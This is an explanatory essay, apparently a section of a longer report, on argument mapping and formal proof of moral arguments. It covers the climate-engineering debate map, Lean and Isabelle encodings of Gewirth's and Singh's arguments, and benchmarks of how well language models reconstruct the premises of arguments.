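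They extracted the arguments from the texts in an annotated bibliography, presented a draft map at a symposium and a workshop in 2010, and revised it in response to comments. They regarded the map as preliminary because they wrote out only some of the arguments premise by premise and sketched the rest in a sentence or two. Because more than a dozen technologies were under discussion, they wrote the arguments about an unspecified "technology T". A reader has to substitute a particular technology before judging whether the premises are true.

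In work commissioned by a ministry, Betz and Cacean wanted their advice to be conditional for a political reason. They argued that in a democracy elected decision-makers choose the aims of policy, and that scientific advisers should not presuppose moral views of their own. Ethical experts therefore "can only set forth conditional normative recommendations". These are conditional moral results: if people share certain moral assumptions and accept a certain forecast, a certain policy follows.

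At the centre of the map is an argument for research:

1. The technology should be ready for use at some time in the future.
2. Starting research now will probably make it ready in time.
3. No better alternative would make it ready in time.
4. The side effects of the research are negligible compared with having the technology ready.
5. If all this is so, research ought to start now.
6. Therefore, research ought to start now.

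Hardly anyone in the debate had stated this argument. Betz and Cacean inferred it from the supporting arguments and objections people offered, most of which make sense only as disputes about one of its premises. Participants argued at length about premise 1 and a good deal about premise 4, but paid little attention to premise 3. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner was among the few to question it, suggesting that preparing now for an intervention fifty years away would waste resources.

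Betz and Cacean also argued that premises 1, 3 and 4 are individually necessary, so that research would be wrong if any of them were false. Like a reversal, this argument depends on background assumptions, here that the purpose of the research is to make the technology ready. Some scientists instead wanted research to expose the dangers before anyone used the technology in haste, and they could reject premise 1 and still support research.

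To show how decision-makers could use the map, Betz and Cacean worked out four sample positions and what each would have to reject.

| Position | Reasons accepted | What it must reject |
|---|---|---|
| Develop ways to brighten clouds over the oceans | It is easier and more efficient than cutting emissions | The priority of cutting emissions, and all five arguments for that priority |
| Study ocean fertilisation to reveal its risks | Using it would be wrong, and research would discourage hasty use | Every argument that it should be ready for use |
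| Do not develop stratospheric aerosols | Research shifts risks onto later generations, and the people affected cannot give informed consent | Every argument for the research |
| Develop machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air | Only such methods can bring concentrations down to a safe level | Every argument that using them would be wrong |

The map shows that the ocean-fertilisation position, which supports research but opposes use, is coherent, though it may look inconsistent to people who think of the debate as having two sides. However, coherence is a weak test, because a person can coherently reject an argument just by naming a premise they think is false, without giving any reason for thinking so.

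The map also showed that both sides rely on the same moral principle, which is that when nobody has reliable probabilities and the worst outcomes are catastrophic, one should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Supporters use it to argue that climate engineering might one day be a lesser evil than unchecked warming, while opponents use it to argue against deployment, because climate engineering might make the worst outcome even worse. People who agree on the principle can therefore still disagree about climate engineering, partly because they disagree on a factual question about the climate.

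### When reasons have to be weighed

In many of these arguments, a single premise contains the hardest moral judgement. One argument against research lists seven harmful side effects, such as weaker efforts to cut emissions and control of the technology by big business, and then takes as a premise that they clearly outweigh all the benefits. Other arguments mention only one consequence, and Betz and Cacean point out that these need an unstated premise that no opposing moral reason outweighs it. Nobody in the debate had argued explicitly for a particular way of weighing side effects, so the map could show where the weighing took place but not any arguments supporting it.

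Deductive form can also exaggerate disagreement. Someone who doubts that research would require risky field tests, one of the seven side effects, has to reject the argument. But she may think the other six are bad enough on their own, and so accept the conclusion for almost the same reasons.

The philosopher W. D. Ross held in 1930 that duties such as keeping promises and helping others are only *prima facie*. Each always counts in favour of an act, but another may outweigh it, and no rule settles which one wins. Jonathan Dancy, who defends *moral particularism*, went further. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) he argued that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or even count against it, in another. For example, borrowing a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but Dancy thinks the borrower has no such reason if the lender stole it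 from a library. Similarly, people's enjoyment of an event usually counts in its favour, but a crowd's enjoyment of a public hanging makes it worse.

Argument maps can represent this kind of variation. In the climate debate, supporters combine the claim that climate engineering is comparatively easy with premises about efficiency to argue for having it ready, while critics combine the same claim with premises about what is wrong with technological civilisation to argue against using it. Neither group has to hold that ease always counts the same way, because a premise supports a conclusion only together with the other premises in the argument.

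Particularists question whether anyone can complete the list of co-premises. A defender of principles might hold that the reason for returning the book was always "she borrowed it from someone entitled to lend it", which covers the theft. Dancy replies that this confuses reasons with the conditions that let them operate. Someone who keeps a promise does so because they promised. In his view, the reason doesn't include the conditions for acting on it, such as that nobody forced them to promise, that they can do what they promised, and that no stronger reason opposes it. He also doubts that the list of conditions is finite. If he is right, no finite list of ordinary facts and general rules will imply that Lena ought to return the book. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, who are critics of particularism, answer that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples, so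 there must be some pattern to learn. If so, true general premises exist, but we would still have to find them.

A mapmaker can still make the argument valid by writing the weighing itself as a premise:

1. Lena's having borrowed the book counts in favour of returning it.
2. Her sister's need for it counts against returning it.
3. In this case the borrowing outweighs her sister's need, and nothing else matters.
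4. Therefore, Lena ought to return the book.

Any weighing, even a particularist's, can take this form. But premise 3 implies the conclusion on its own, so the other two premises are redundant. Anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt premise 3 for the same reasons. Adding premise 3 is close to the trick of adding "if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion".

The premise has some content. If two people accept premises 1 and 2 but disagree about premise 3, they know they agree about the facts and about which considerations are relevant, and disagree only about the relative importance of those considerations. In *Petitio principii and circular argumentation*, Betz argues that we have to judge case by case whether an argument that begs the question is defective.

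A general weighing premise is more useful because readers can test it against other cases. "What someone owes a lender outweighs a relative's need" applies to more than the book. If Lena had borrowed Omar's car and her sister needed it to get to hospital, few people would want her to return the car first, so even a reader who finds the premise attractive has a reason to reject or narrow it. Premise 3 covers only the present case, so no other case can count against it. Particularists expect every general weighing premise to fail somewhere. On their view, a conditional moral result about what someone ought to do, all things considered, must contain a premise that people can judge only by judging the case itself.

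Mapmakers can also leave the weighing out of the premises. The software that Cullen and colleagues used lets people draw thicker lines for stronger reasons, but line thickness does not determine what several reasons add up to. The philosopher John Horty uses a logic that treats reasons as default rules, which hold unless something switches them off or a higher-priority rule overrides them. Lena then does not have to rule out every possible exception before inferring that she ought to return the book. But new information can overturn her conclusion while all her premises remain true, so her argument is no longer valid in the sense used here. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, who encoded part of the climate map in the proof assistant Isabelle, acknowledge in *Higher-order Logic as Lingua Franca* (2020) that such logics are possible, but they chose to treat arguments as deductions. That choice puts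 everything that could be wrong with an argument into its premises, many of them unstated.

### Does mapping improve people's judgement?

Most of the evidence comes from teaching. In 2004 Charles Twardy reported that students who practised mapping with computer software gained more than three times as much on a critical-thinking test, taken at the start and end of the course, as students taught by other methods. He was comparing different courses, so differences between the students or teachers may explain part of the result. *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, by Davies, Barnett and van Gelder, who promote the method, cites similar before-and-after studies of university students and intelligence analysts. These studies compare gains with those of other groups or with average gains from earlier reviews.

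Cullen and colleagues ran a more careful study at Princeton University. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students took a 12-week seminar in which they spent about ten hours a week mapping passages from philosophy papers, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion. They received detailed written feedback on every problem set. The 56 students in the control group took ordinary courses. The researchers could not assign students at random, but they recruited the control group mainly from students who had wanted to join the seminar and had not got a place.

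Both groups took a logical reasoning section from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start and end of the semester. The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and the control students 0.5 more. The difference in improvement was 0.71 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04. Cullen and colleagues compare this difference to the gap between the median scores at a top-10 and a top-30 law school. Some of the difference reflects the seminar students' lower starting scores, since weaker scorers tended to improve more. After adjusting for this, Cullen and colleagues estimate the seminar's effect at 1.5 questions.

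They also compared essays by 15 seminar students with 44 by students in a lecture course who had done the same readings. A grader who did not know which group wrote each essay rated them for structure, accuracy and understanding. The seminar essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher, though with so few essays the confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.48.

The choice of test affects how large the gains look. Most earlier studies, including Twardy's, used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, whose two versions share some questions and are not equally difficult. Cullen and colleagues cite studies in which the same students took both that test and the LSAT, and the effects of mapping were about a third as large on the LSAT.

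The Princeton study also does not show that the diagrams caused the improvement. The control students had no special training in analysing arguments, while the seminar students had months of practice, close supervision and feedback. A seminar that taught the same skills in prose might have worked equally well. To find out, Cullen and colleagues began experiments in which newcomers learn from either diagrams or matching prose, then answer questions about the structure of short texts with the same kind of help. These experiments also better match the situation of someone who receives a finished map from an AI system, because the Princeton students learned by drawing maps themselves.

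Even if those experiments showed a clear advantage for diagrams, it would only be an advantage in following the structure of an argument. The LSAT questions have agreed answers that a reader can work out from a short passage, but there is no agreed answer to whether Lena owes more to Omar than to her sister. None of these studies tested whether people who draw maps weigh such reasons better.

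## What can a proof assistant check in a moral argument?

People who draw an argument map judge by eye whether each argument on it is valid. A proof assistant can check this mechanically once someone has written the argument in a formal language. Mathematicians now check large parts of their subject this way, many of them using the proof assistant Lean. Logicians have also formalised a few moral arguments in Isabelle, another proof assistant.

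### From an argument to a checked proof

The argument against hedonism from Nozick's experience machine takes six lines in Lean.

```
theorem hedonism_is_false
    (Hedonism MachineAsGood : Prop)
    (premise1 : Hedonism → MachineAsGood)
    (premise2 : ¬ MachineAsGood) :
    ¬ Hedonism :=
  fun h => premise2 (premise1 h)
```

The first five lines are the formal statement, which introduces two claims that may each be true or false, and gives the premises and the conclusion. The arrow means "if … then" and the sign ¬ means "not". The last line is the proof. It takes any proof h that hedonism is true, uses premise 1 to get a proof that the machine life is as good, and uses premise 2 to derive a contradiction. In Lean, a method that turns every proof of a claim into a contradiction is a proof that the claim is false.

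A small program called the *kernel* checks that each step of a proof follows the kernel's rules. It rejects a faulty proof wherever it came from, so mistakes outside the kernel, including those of any AI system that suggests proofs, don't endanger the result. Users have to trust only a few thousand lines of code, which many people have examined.

People seldom write out every step of a proof themselves. Isabelle's Sledgehammer tool passes a claim to several automatic provers, then uses the facts they relied on to rebuild a proof for Isabelle's own kernel. Another tool, Nitpick, searches for a small countermodel. Isabelle took 1 minute 50 seconds on a laptop processor to check the file that sets up Parent and Benzmüller's logic of obligation. Nitpick spent 15 of those seconds finding 40 models and countermodels, each described in full so that a reader can inspect it. A failed search doesn't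 prove the claim, since the only countermodels may be too large for Nitpick to find.

### What Lean's list of axioms leaves out

Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a proof depends on, directly or through other theorems. Most mathematics in Lean uses at most three standard axioms, one of them a form of the axiom of choice. If an author has skipped a step with the placeholder `sorry`, the list includes an axiom named `sorryAx`, so readers can tell that the proof is incomplete.

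For the theorem about hedonism, the list is empty because the two moral premises are part of the theorem's statement, like the conditions in Arrow's theorem. A reader who thought the list included all of the argument's assumptions would conclude that hedonism is false without any assumptions. If the author had declared the two premises as axioms instead, the list would include them.

The list also omits definitions. An author could define "hedonism" as the theory that every life is equally good, and the list would look the same. The list shows which axioms the proof uses, but not whether the theorem needs them or whether they contradict one another. Any conclusion follows from contradictory axioms, and the kernel accepts the proof. Kurt Gödel's 1970 sketch of an argument for the existence of God used contradictory axioms. Parent and Benzmüller recall that nobody noticed until 2013, when an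 automatic prover called Leo-II derived a contradiction from them. Nitpick can often rule out a contradiction by finding a model in which all the axioms are true.

### Gewirth's argument for rights

In *Reason and Morality* (1978) the American philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must, to avoid contradicting themselves, accept that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being. He called this the Principle of Generic Consistency. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, encoded his argument in Isabelle. It runs from the viewpoint of a single agent:

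1. I act for a purpose I have chosen.
2. So the purpose is good in my eyes.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere with them.
6. Every agent can reason in this way, so every agent has this right.

The Isabelle version has nine axioms, along with definitions of "agent" and "right". Some simply restate Gewirth's steps, but Fuenmayor and Benzmüller found that the conclusion did not follow until they added premises he had not stated. These include the following:

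- If something is possible, and is necessarily good for an agent, then it ought to be the case.
- Someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state of affairs cannot come about.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible. (Gewirth had used the more familiar principle that "ought" implies "can".)

With these premises, automatic provers found every step, and Isabelle checks the whole proof in under a second. Nitpick found a model of the axioms with one individual and two possible worlds, so the axioms are consistent.

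Fuenmayor and Benzmüller do not defend Gewirth's theory, and people still have to judge the added premises. The first of these contains the most disputed step in the argument. Alasdair MacIntyre, for example, objected that needing something is different from having a right to it. The formula makes the step easy to see because it begins with what is good *for a particular agent* and ends with an "ought" that is not relative to anyone. A reader who finds the step unconvincing can reject the premise, and the proof then gives them no reason to accept the conclusion.

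The premise about interference is doubtful for a different reason. It implies that if a drought makes someone's well-being impossible, some person has interfered with it. Gewirth's words do not commit him to this.

### Hidden premises in the climate debate

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller applied the same tools to part of Betz and Cacean's map of the climate-engineering debate. They write each argument as a deduction and use a prover to check whether the conclusion follows. If it does not, they add a premise and try again, aiming for a consistent set with no unnecessary premises. They found that arguments from this public debate seemed to need unstated premises even more than philosophers' arguments did.

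Suppose a critic argues that nobody can predict the side effects of spraying sulphur into the stratosphere, so doing it would be wrong. A model finder will produce a situation in which the effects are unpredictable and the spraying is permissible. So the critic needs another premise, perhaps that deploying any technology with unpredictable effects is wrong. That premise would also imply that deploying most new medicines is wrong, so the critic may prefer one restricted to effects that are global or irreversible.

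The software can show that a premise is missing, but people have to decide which premise the critic meant. Choosing the weakest one that closes the gap does not help, because that is "if the effects are unpredictable, spraying is wrong", which only restates the step in doubt. Any more informative premise commits the critic to something they did not say.

An arrow between arguments in an argument map can depend on unstated premises too. Suppose one argument concludes that a technology can't be ready without large field tests, and another that such tests are wrong. To attack the claim that the technology ought to be ready, the two arguments need the further premise that it is never right to aim at something that can be achieved only by wrongdoing. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller therefore treat an attack as an argument with premises of its own.

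Consistency can also depend on how much detail the map includes. Earlier work on Gödel's argument first treated each box in the map as a single unanalysed claim, then filled in its logical structure. Some results about which claims were consistent no longer held once that structure was added.

### Singh's proof that lying is wrong

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh 2022) encodes Immanuel Kant's Formula of Universal Law, which tells people to act only on maxims that they could will everyone to follow. Singh represents a maxim as a set of circumstances, an act and a goal, such as "when short of cash, falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money". Following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, Singh counts a maxim as failing Kant's test if it would defeat its own goal once everyone adopted it. The loan maxim fails because nobody would lend if everyone made false promises to repay.

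Singh added Kant's law as an axiom to a logic of obligation. It led to a contradiction if it covered maxims like "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". Singh therefore restricted the law to *well-formed* maxims, whose circumstances do not already contain the act or the goal, and Nitpick then found a model. The theorem that lying is prohibited has five assumptions besides Kant's law:

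1. The maxim consists of circumstances, an act and a goal.
2. The maxim is well-formed.
3. It is a maxim of lying, so the act requires knowingly uttering a falsehood and the goal requires someone to believe it.
4. If everyone utters a given falsehood, nobody believes it.
5. The circumstances hold.

The proof that Isabelle checked cites only assumptions 1, 2 and 5 and Kant's law, although Singh's caption says that it relies on assumptions 3 and 4. Those two assumptions seem essential to the argument that if everyone lied, nobody would believe the lie, so lying would defeat its own goal. But the checked proof doesn't depend on what lying is or on whether people trust each other.

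This result comes from the definition of "well-formed". Singh meant to require that the circumstances not guarantee the act or the goal. The published formula instead requires that, in every possible world, the circumstances hold, the person does not perform the act, and the goal is not achieved. A person therefore never acts on a well-formed maxim, so "everyone adopts this maxim" is always false. A maxim fails Kant's test if the sentence "if everyone adopts this maxim, it does not achieve its goal" is true, and an "if" sentence with a false first part counts as true. Every well-formed maxim therefore fails the test, and the law prohibits it, including a maxim of keeping promises in order to be trustworthy.

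Singh's companion proof that joking is permissible also assumes that the maxim is well-formed, so Kant's law as encoded also prohibits joking. If "permissible" means "not prohibited", the proof's assumptions contradict the law, and any statement can be derived from the two together.

The kernel was right to accept both theorems, because they follow from the formulas as written. Singh also tested the system against eight properties that Kantian ethics should have. It passed all eight tests, while the logic without Kant's law passed none. But three of the tests check whether the system prohibits certain acts, and a system that prohibits too much will pass those.

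Even with a correct definition, people would have to decide which maxim describes an act, because the software takes the description as given. Singh notes that "when my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money" passes Kant's test, since few people have that name. Singh's system permits lying to the murderer in Kant's example who comes to the door looking for a victim, because Singh follows Korsgaard in describing the act as lying to a liar.

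### Tracing the postulates a proof uses

In a proof as short as Singh's, readers can find unused assumptions by reading the script. Benzmüller (2026), in *Proofs Without Nominals*, developed tools that trace assumptions through hundreds of proofs. He studied versions of Gödel's argument that later logicians had repaired. The argument derives the existence of a God-like being from axioms about "positive" properties. Though not a moral argument, it also rests on a few contestable axioms, and readers want to know which of them each conclusion uses. Benzmüller verified his theorems in both Isabelle and Lean. In Lean, he used a built-in command to list the postulates behind each result. Isabelle records full proofs only on request, so he used a program that reads the recorded proofs and collects the postulates.

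A list of the axioms a proof uses does not show which cases of those axioms the proof relies on. Under one axiom of Gödel's ontological argument, a conjunction of any number of positive properties is itself positive. Benzmüller used it to quickly answer three questions that he and the logician Dana Scott had left open, but his proofs applied the axiom to a conjunction of *no* properties, a case that Gödel need not have intended. Benzmüller thought this made the answers too easy to be convincing. He limited the axiom to conjunctions of at least two different properties and proved the answers again, although one version of the argument needed a further change.

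Benzmüller also checked whether the proofs stayed within the language of the argument. Isabelle and Lean have terms that can refer to a particular possible world, but the modal logic of Gödel's argument does not. A proof that uses such a term is correct in the proof assistant but may not be a proof in the argument's own logic. His detector examines the terms that each proof substitutes into the axioms. He ran it on 427 results from the earlier study, and it certified 313 of the proofs as they stood. In the other 114, automatic provers had introduced terms that it could not certify, but each of those results also has a proof that passes. The earlier study had reported that one theorem needed an assumption about how possible worlds are related, but the audit showed that it does not.

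Benzmüller developed the detector and the Lean proofs with Anthropic's AI system Claude, and the detector needed several corrections. Five followed an outside reader's reviews. Another followed a proof by Björn Lindheim, who worked with AI agents. Benzmüller had conjectured that the detector would catch every proof that used a name for a world. Lindheim's proof used one undetected, by putting it in a place that the detectors for both systems skipped. Benzmüller corrected the detectors, and some of their verdicts changed. Lindheim's proof was valid, so the proof assistants were right to accept it. The mistake was in the newer software that reports what a proof relies on, and a kernel does not check that software.

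### One sentence, two formulas

The *formalisation gap* is the possible difference in meaning between a sentence people accept and the formula a machine checks. Singh's definition of "well-formed" contains a slip that a careful reader could correct. The meanings can also differ without any mistake, because a sentence can have more than one reasonable translation.

The sentence "one ought to do what is best" has two readings, because "best" can mean *at least as good as every alternative* or *not worse than any alternative*. In the logic that Parent and Benzmüller use, something is obligatory if it is true in all the best possible worlds. Suppose a doctor can save either one patient's sight or another's hearing, and the two outcomes are incomparable. Both outcomes are best in the second sense, so the doctor may choose either. Neither is best in the first sense, because neither is at least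 as good as the other, so neither choice is permitted. Since there are then no best worlds, every claim counts as true in all of them, so the doctor is obliged to save the patient's sight and also obliged not to.

The two readings also give different results for the mere-addition argument. Parent and Benzmüller's version has three premises: population A is better than a larger and worse-off population (here called Z), A+ is at least as good as A, and Z is better than A+. They define "better" through permission, so that A is better than Z if A is permitted and Z is forbidden when the choice is between them. They used Isabelle to check whether the premises conflict under various assumptions about how possible worlds compare.

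| Assumption about "at least as good as" | Best means "at least as good as every alternative" | Best means "not worse than any alternative" |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive, and any two worlds are comparable | conflict | conflict |
| Transitive | conflict | conflict, unless there are infinitely many worlds |
| Any two worlds are comparable, but small differences may not count | conflict | conflict |
| Only "better than" need be transitive | no conflict | conflict, unless there are infinitely many worlds |
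| No cycles of "better than" | no conflict | no conflict |

The fourth row shows that weakening transitivity a little avoids the paradox on the first reading but, with finitely many worlds, not on the second. On the first reading, Z can fail to be best merely because it is incomparable with one way in which A might turn out. "A is better than Z" is then a weaker claim, so it is easier to combine with the other premises. Parent and Benzmüller say in their summary that this escape works on either reading, but their table of results contradicts this.

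One step in translating the English into a formula also hides a premise. The reason given for the claim about A+ is that adding lives worth living cannot make a population worse, and "hence" A+ is at least as good as A. This inference needs completeness, the assumption that any two outcomes are comparable. The assumption enters during translation, so no list of axioms will mention it.

### The logic as an assumption

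The choice of logic can decide whether premises conflict at all. Consider four claims about Lena, who has borrowed Omar's book:

- She ought to return it.
- It ought to be that if she returns it, she tells him she is coming.
- If she does not return it, she ought not to tell him she is coming.
- She does not return it.

It is reasonable to hold all four claims, but the standard logic of obligation, on the usual translation, makes them inconsistent. The first two imply that she ought to tell him she is coming, the last two imply that she ought not to, and that logic rules out conflicting duties. Logicians call this Chisholm's paradox. Singh avoids it, as do Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, by using a logic that relates each obligation to circumstances, so that duties which apply only after someone has done wrong do not clash with the original duty.

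Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also had to choose what "valid" means. Gewirth claimed that his conclusion was necessary, but they could confirm this only under the philosopher David Kaplan's notion of validity, on which a sentence is valid if it is true whenever anyone utters it. "I am here now" is valid in this sense, even though the speaker might have been somewhere else. A reader who thinks moral principles must be necessary in a stronger sense could accept every step of the proof and still deny that Gewirth established what he claimed.

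These logics are written into the proof assistant largely as definitions that specify what terms such as "obligatory" or "valid" mean in terms of possible worlds. An author who wanted to list every assumption would have to include these definitions.

### Does formal proof shrink the human task?

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) responds to the worry that AI systems produce text faster than anyone can read it. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to hundreds of pages, but the theorem fits on one line. Miranda, a computer scientist at Stanford, argues that if an AI system writes such a proof in Lean and the kernel checks it, the human reader needs to hold in mind only "the statement, the definitions, and the assumptions". Miranda grants that checking these is not trivial, and warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof. The post offers no experiments.

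A proof assistant saves more work when the proof is much longer than the definitions and assumptions that a person must still judge. For Fermat's theorem the difference is enormous, but in the moral arguments it is small or absent. The proof from Gewirth's nine axioms and two definitions fits on a page. Singh's proof has three steps and rests on five definitions, five assumptions and Kant's law. A person who could judge all of these could probably follow the proof as well. The software would save more work on Arrhenius's longer theorems, or on a collection of hundreds of results like Benzmüller's. For short arguments, its main benefit is revealing missing premises and contradictions.

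The mistakes were also in the short part, the definitions and axioms. Singh's slip is in a one-line definition, and the doubtful claim about droughts follows from a single axiom. Mathematicians have some protection against such errors because thousands of people have used the same definitions of terms like "prime number" to prove familiar theorems. If one of those definitions were wrong, a familiar theorem would soon fail. People who formalise moral arguments usually have to write their own definitions of terms like "interferes with" or "well-formed maxim", and few others ever use them.

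Readers can get some of the same protection by using a proof assistant to check what else the premises imply. If a reader replaces the lie in Singh's theorem with a kept promise, Isabelle still accepts the proof. If a reader uses Nitpick to search for a model of Gewirth's axioms in which a person's well-being is impossible but nobody has interfered with it, the search finds none, because the axioms exclude that case. Judging these results takes much less knowledge of logic than reading the definitions, but someone still has to think of the cases to try.

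## How well do AI systems find and state the premises of moral arguments?

Fuenmayor, Benzmüller and Singh wrote out the premises of their moral arguments before software could check them. An AI system that offered conditional moral results would have to do the same. In 2025 and 2026 researchers began to measure how well language models can do this, mostly by asking them to recover the premises of arguments that people had written.

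### Recovering arguments from an encyclopedia

*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small benchmark built from three articles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The articles cover consequentialism (which judges acts by their results), deontology (which judges them by duties) and virtue ethics (which starts from good character). The language model Qwen3.7-Max extracted arguments from the articles and rewrote each as a list of premises and a conclusion. Expert reviewers kept about two-thirds of them. The rest misstated the article, had premises that did not support the conclusion, or had a conclusion that was trivial given the premises.

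Each remaining argument yields up to two questions. In a *forward* question, the model gets the premises and a passage from the article and must state the conclusion. In a *backward* question, it gets the conclusion and the passage and must list the premises. Backward questions are closer to what a conditional moral result requires.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, decides which claims in an answer match the reference version. The F1 score combines *precision*, the share of the answer's claims that match, with *recall*, the share of the reference claims that the answer includes. It is twice their product divided by their sum. If the reference has one conclusion and a model lists four, including the correct one, its precision is 0.25 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.4. If it had listed only the correct one, its F1 would be 1.

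Kierans and colleagues ran twelve models three times each. Average scores ranged from 0.39 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.51 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model did better on backward questions, by about 0.08 on average. The premises usually appear in the passage, whereas a model has to work out the conclusion from several premises together. Giving models the theory's name, definitions of its concepts or the full article helped little.

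### How answer format lowered the scores

Kierans and colleagues first suspected that models were refusing to argue for theories they had learned to resist. They read the reasoning that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out before its answers and found no sign of this. They did find three other ways in which it lost points:

- It often listed three to six conclusions when the reference had one.
- It split a compound claim, such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong", into two correct halves. The judge compared each half with the whole, found no match, and gave a score of 0.
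- It stated a more general conclusion than the one in the reference.

They then ran five models with different instructions. Telling the model how many premises the argument had was the most effective change. On backward questions, it raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 0.51 to 0.66 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.52 to 0.68. A short explanation of what counts as an argument helped most models. Asking for the single most likely conclusion helped GPT-5.1 but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score to 0.20, because a model that may guess only once gets no credit if the guess is wrong.

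Each of the five models scored between 0.65 and 0.68 with the instructions that suited it best. Kierans and colleagues point out that this range overstates performance, because they chose each model's best instructions after seeing the results. When they gave all five models the same improved instructions, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58. GPT-5.1 then led by about 0.09, almost entirely because of its scores on forward questions.

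Telling a model the number of premises also gives it a large hint. Someone who asks an AI system what a moral conclusion rests on does not know how many premises there are, and a missing premise is the mistake they most need to avoid. So the lower score, from the models that had to decide when the list was complete, may be closer to how models would do in practice.

### What the benchmark can show

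The scores depend on a judge that agreed only moderately with a human rater on a hand-labelled sample. Cohen's kappa was about 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both accepted half of the possible matches, they would have agreed on 76% of them. The sample contained answers from only two models, neither among the five in the follow-up, so the judge may be less reliable on other models' phrasing. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of those five, so it graded its own answers.

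One annotator built the reference set from arguments that a single model had proposed. Nobody has yet given the questions to human experts, so it is unclear whether 0.6 is a poor score or close to what a philosopher would get. The results come from only three articles, so they may not extend to other parts of ethics.

The models may also have relied on memorized arguments. When Kierans and colleagues removed the passage from the forward questions, scores barely fell and often rose. They conclude that models learned these famous arguments in training and can restate them without the text. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether models can find the premises of an unfamiliar argument.

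Matching a reference list is also different from finding premises that a conclusion needs. One of the example prompts gives three premises for the claim that pleasure is not the only thing of intrinsic value:

1. If only pleasure and pain mattered, it would be irrational to refuse an experience machine that guarantees the most pleasure and no pain.
2. It is not irrational to refuse.
3. Refusing is rational because friendship, knowledge and achievement are valuable in themselves, whatever pleasure they bring.

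Premises 1 and 2 together imply that something besides pleasure and pain matters. Premise 3 implies the same conclusion on its own, since friendship could not be valuable in itself if only pleasure were. The three premises are therefore redundant as a set, and they contain two arguments that a hedonist would want to judge separately. A model that returned only premises 1 and 2 would have given a tidier argument, but its recall would be two-thirds and its F1 0.8.

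Heldring and Torres (2026), in *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis*, propose a comparison that uses more logic. They count a list of premises as part of an argument only if the premises are consistent and none can be dropped. They then score two arguments on how many of their premises are logically equivalent and how many consequences their conclusions share. A model that recovers half of a two-part conclusion therefore gets some credit instead of none, but a model that splits a two-part premise still gets none for it, because neither half is equivalent to the whole. Equivalence can also be hard to judge. The paper's example pairs "John is Susan's brother" with "Susan is John's sister", which are equivalent only if John is male and Susan is female.

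### Reconstruction with a solver in the loop

Other researchers have tried to make the reconstruction itself more reliable. Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, wanted to detect reviews of machine-learning papers whose criticisms rest on false premises. Reviewers leave many premises unstated, and a language model that Ryu and colleagues simply asked to write out the full argument mostly failed. They built an engine that works in a loop:

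1. A language model lists the premises, stated and unstated, and the conclusion.
2. It translates them into logical formulas.
3. A *solver*, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together, tests the premises with the negation of the conclusion. If they cannot all be true, the argument is valid. If they can, or if the argument is circular, the model starts again.
4. The model translates the formulas of a valid argument back into English.
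5. The model compares this English version with the original text. If it finds the version unfaithful, it starts again with its own objections as guidance.

The engine runs for at most ten rounds. Because of step 4, people read a version derived from the formulas the solver checked, which narrows the formalisation gap. With Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the language model, all the reconstructions were valid, and human annotators gave them an average of 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness.

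This engine suited short, deductive criticisms of scientific papers. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, March 2026) extended it to arguments from newspapers, debating handbooks and similar sources, many of them on political and social questions. The new engine checks for fallacies first, so that it does not turn a bad argument into a good one. It also runs separate checks for inaccurate, missing and unnecessary premises, and uses the solver to delete premises that are not needed to prove the conclusion.

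The table compares the two engines with models that received only a prompt. Both engines ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning. The last column shows how often a judge found a system's version more faithful than the new engine's, excluding ties.

| System | Valid reconstructions | Preferred to the new engine's version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompt only, no extended reasoning | 59% | 45% |
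| GPT-5.2, prompt only, with the most reasoning | 81% | 49% |
| 2025 engine | 100% | 21% |
| 2026 engine | 100% | – |

The engines achieve perfect validity mostly because they are designed to keep trying until the solver accepts the argument. The faithfulness column is more informative. The new engine was much more faithful than the old one, but it scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.2 with a prompt. The judge was also a language model, and its judgments matched people's on 89.5% of these comparisons, so an advantage of one or two points means little.

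Deleting unneeded premises does not always leave an irredundant set either. If there are several ways to prove the conclusion, the solver deletes only the premises that appear in none of them. In the argument about the experience machine, premises 1 and 2 give one proof and premise 3 gives another, so all three would stay.

### Premises the author never held

Ryu and colleagues used the new engine to reconstruct 3,175 arguments. On average, a reconstruction had about eight premises, 41% of which were unstated in the original argument. A reader who relied on these reconstructions would often be judging claims that a language model had supplied.

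Suppose a columnist writes, "Zoos keep animals in cages to entertain people, so zoos are wrong." The solver rejects the argument because caging animals for entertainment might be permissible. The model then adds the premise that it is always wrong to confine an animal for entertainment, and the solver accepts the argument. But the columnist may keep a pet budgerigar and think zoos are wrong because of the size of the cages. The faithfulness check is unlikely to catch this, because it compares the reconstruction with a text that mentions neither the pet nor the size of the cages.

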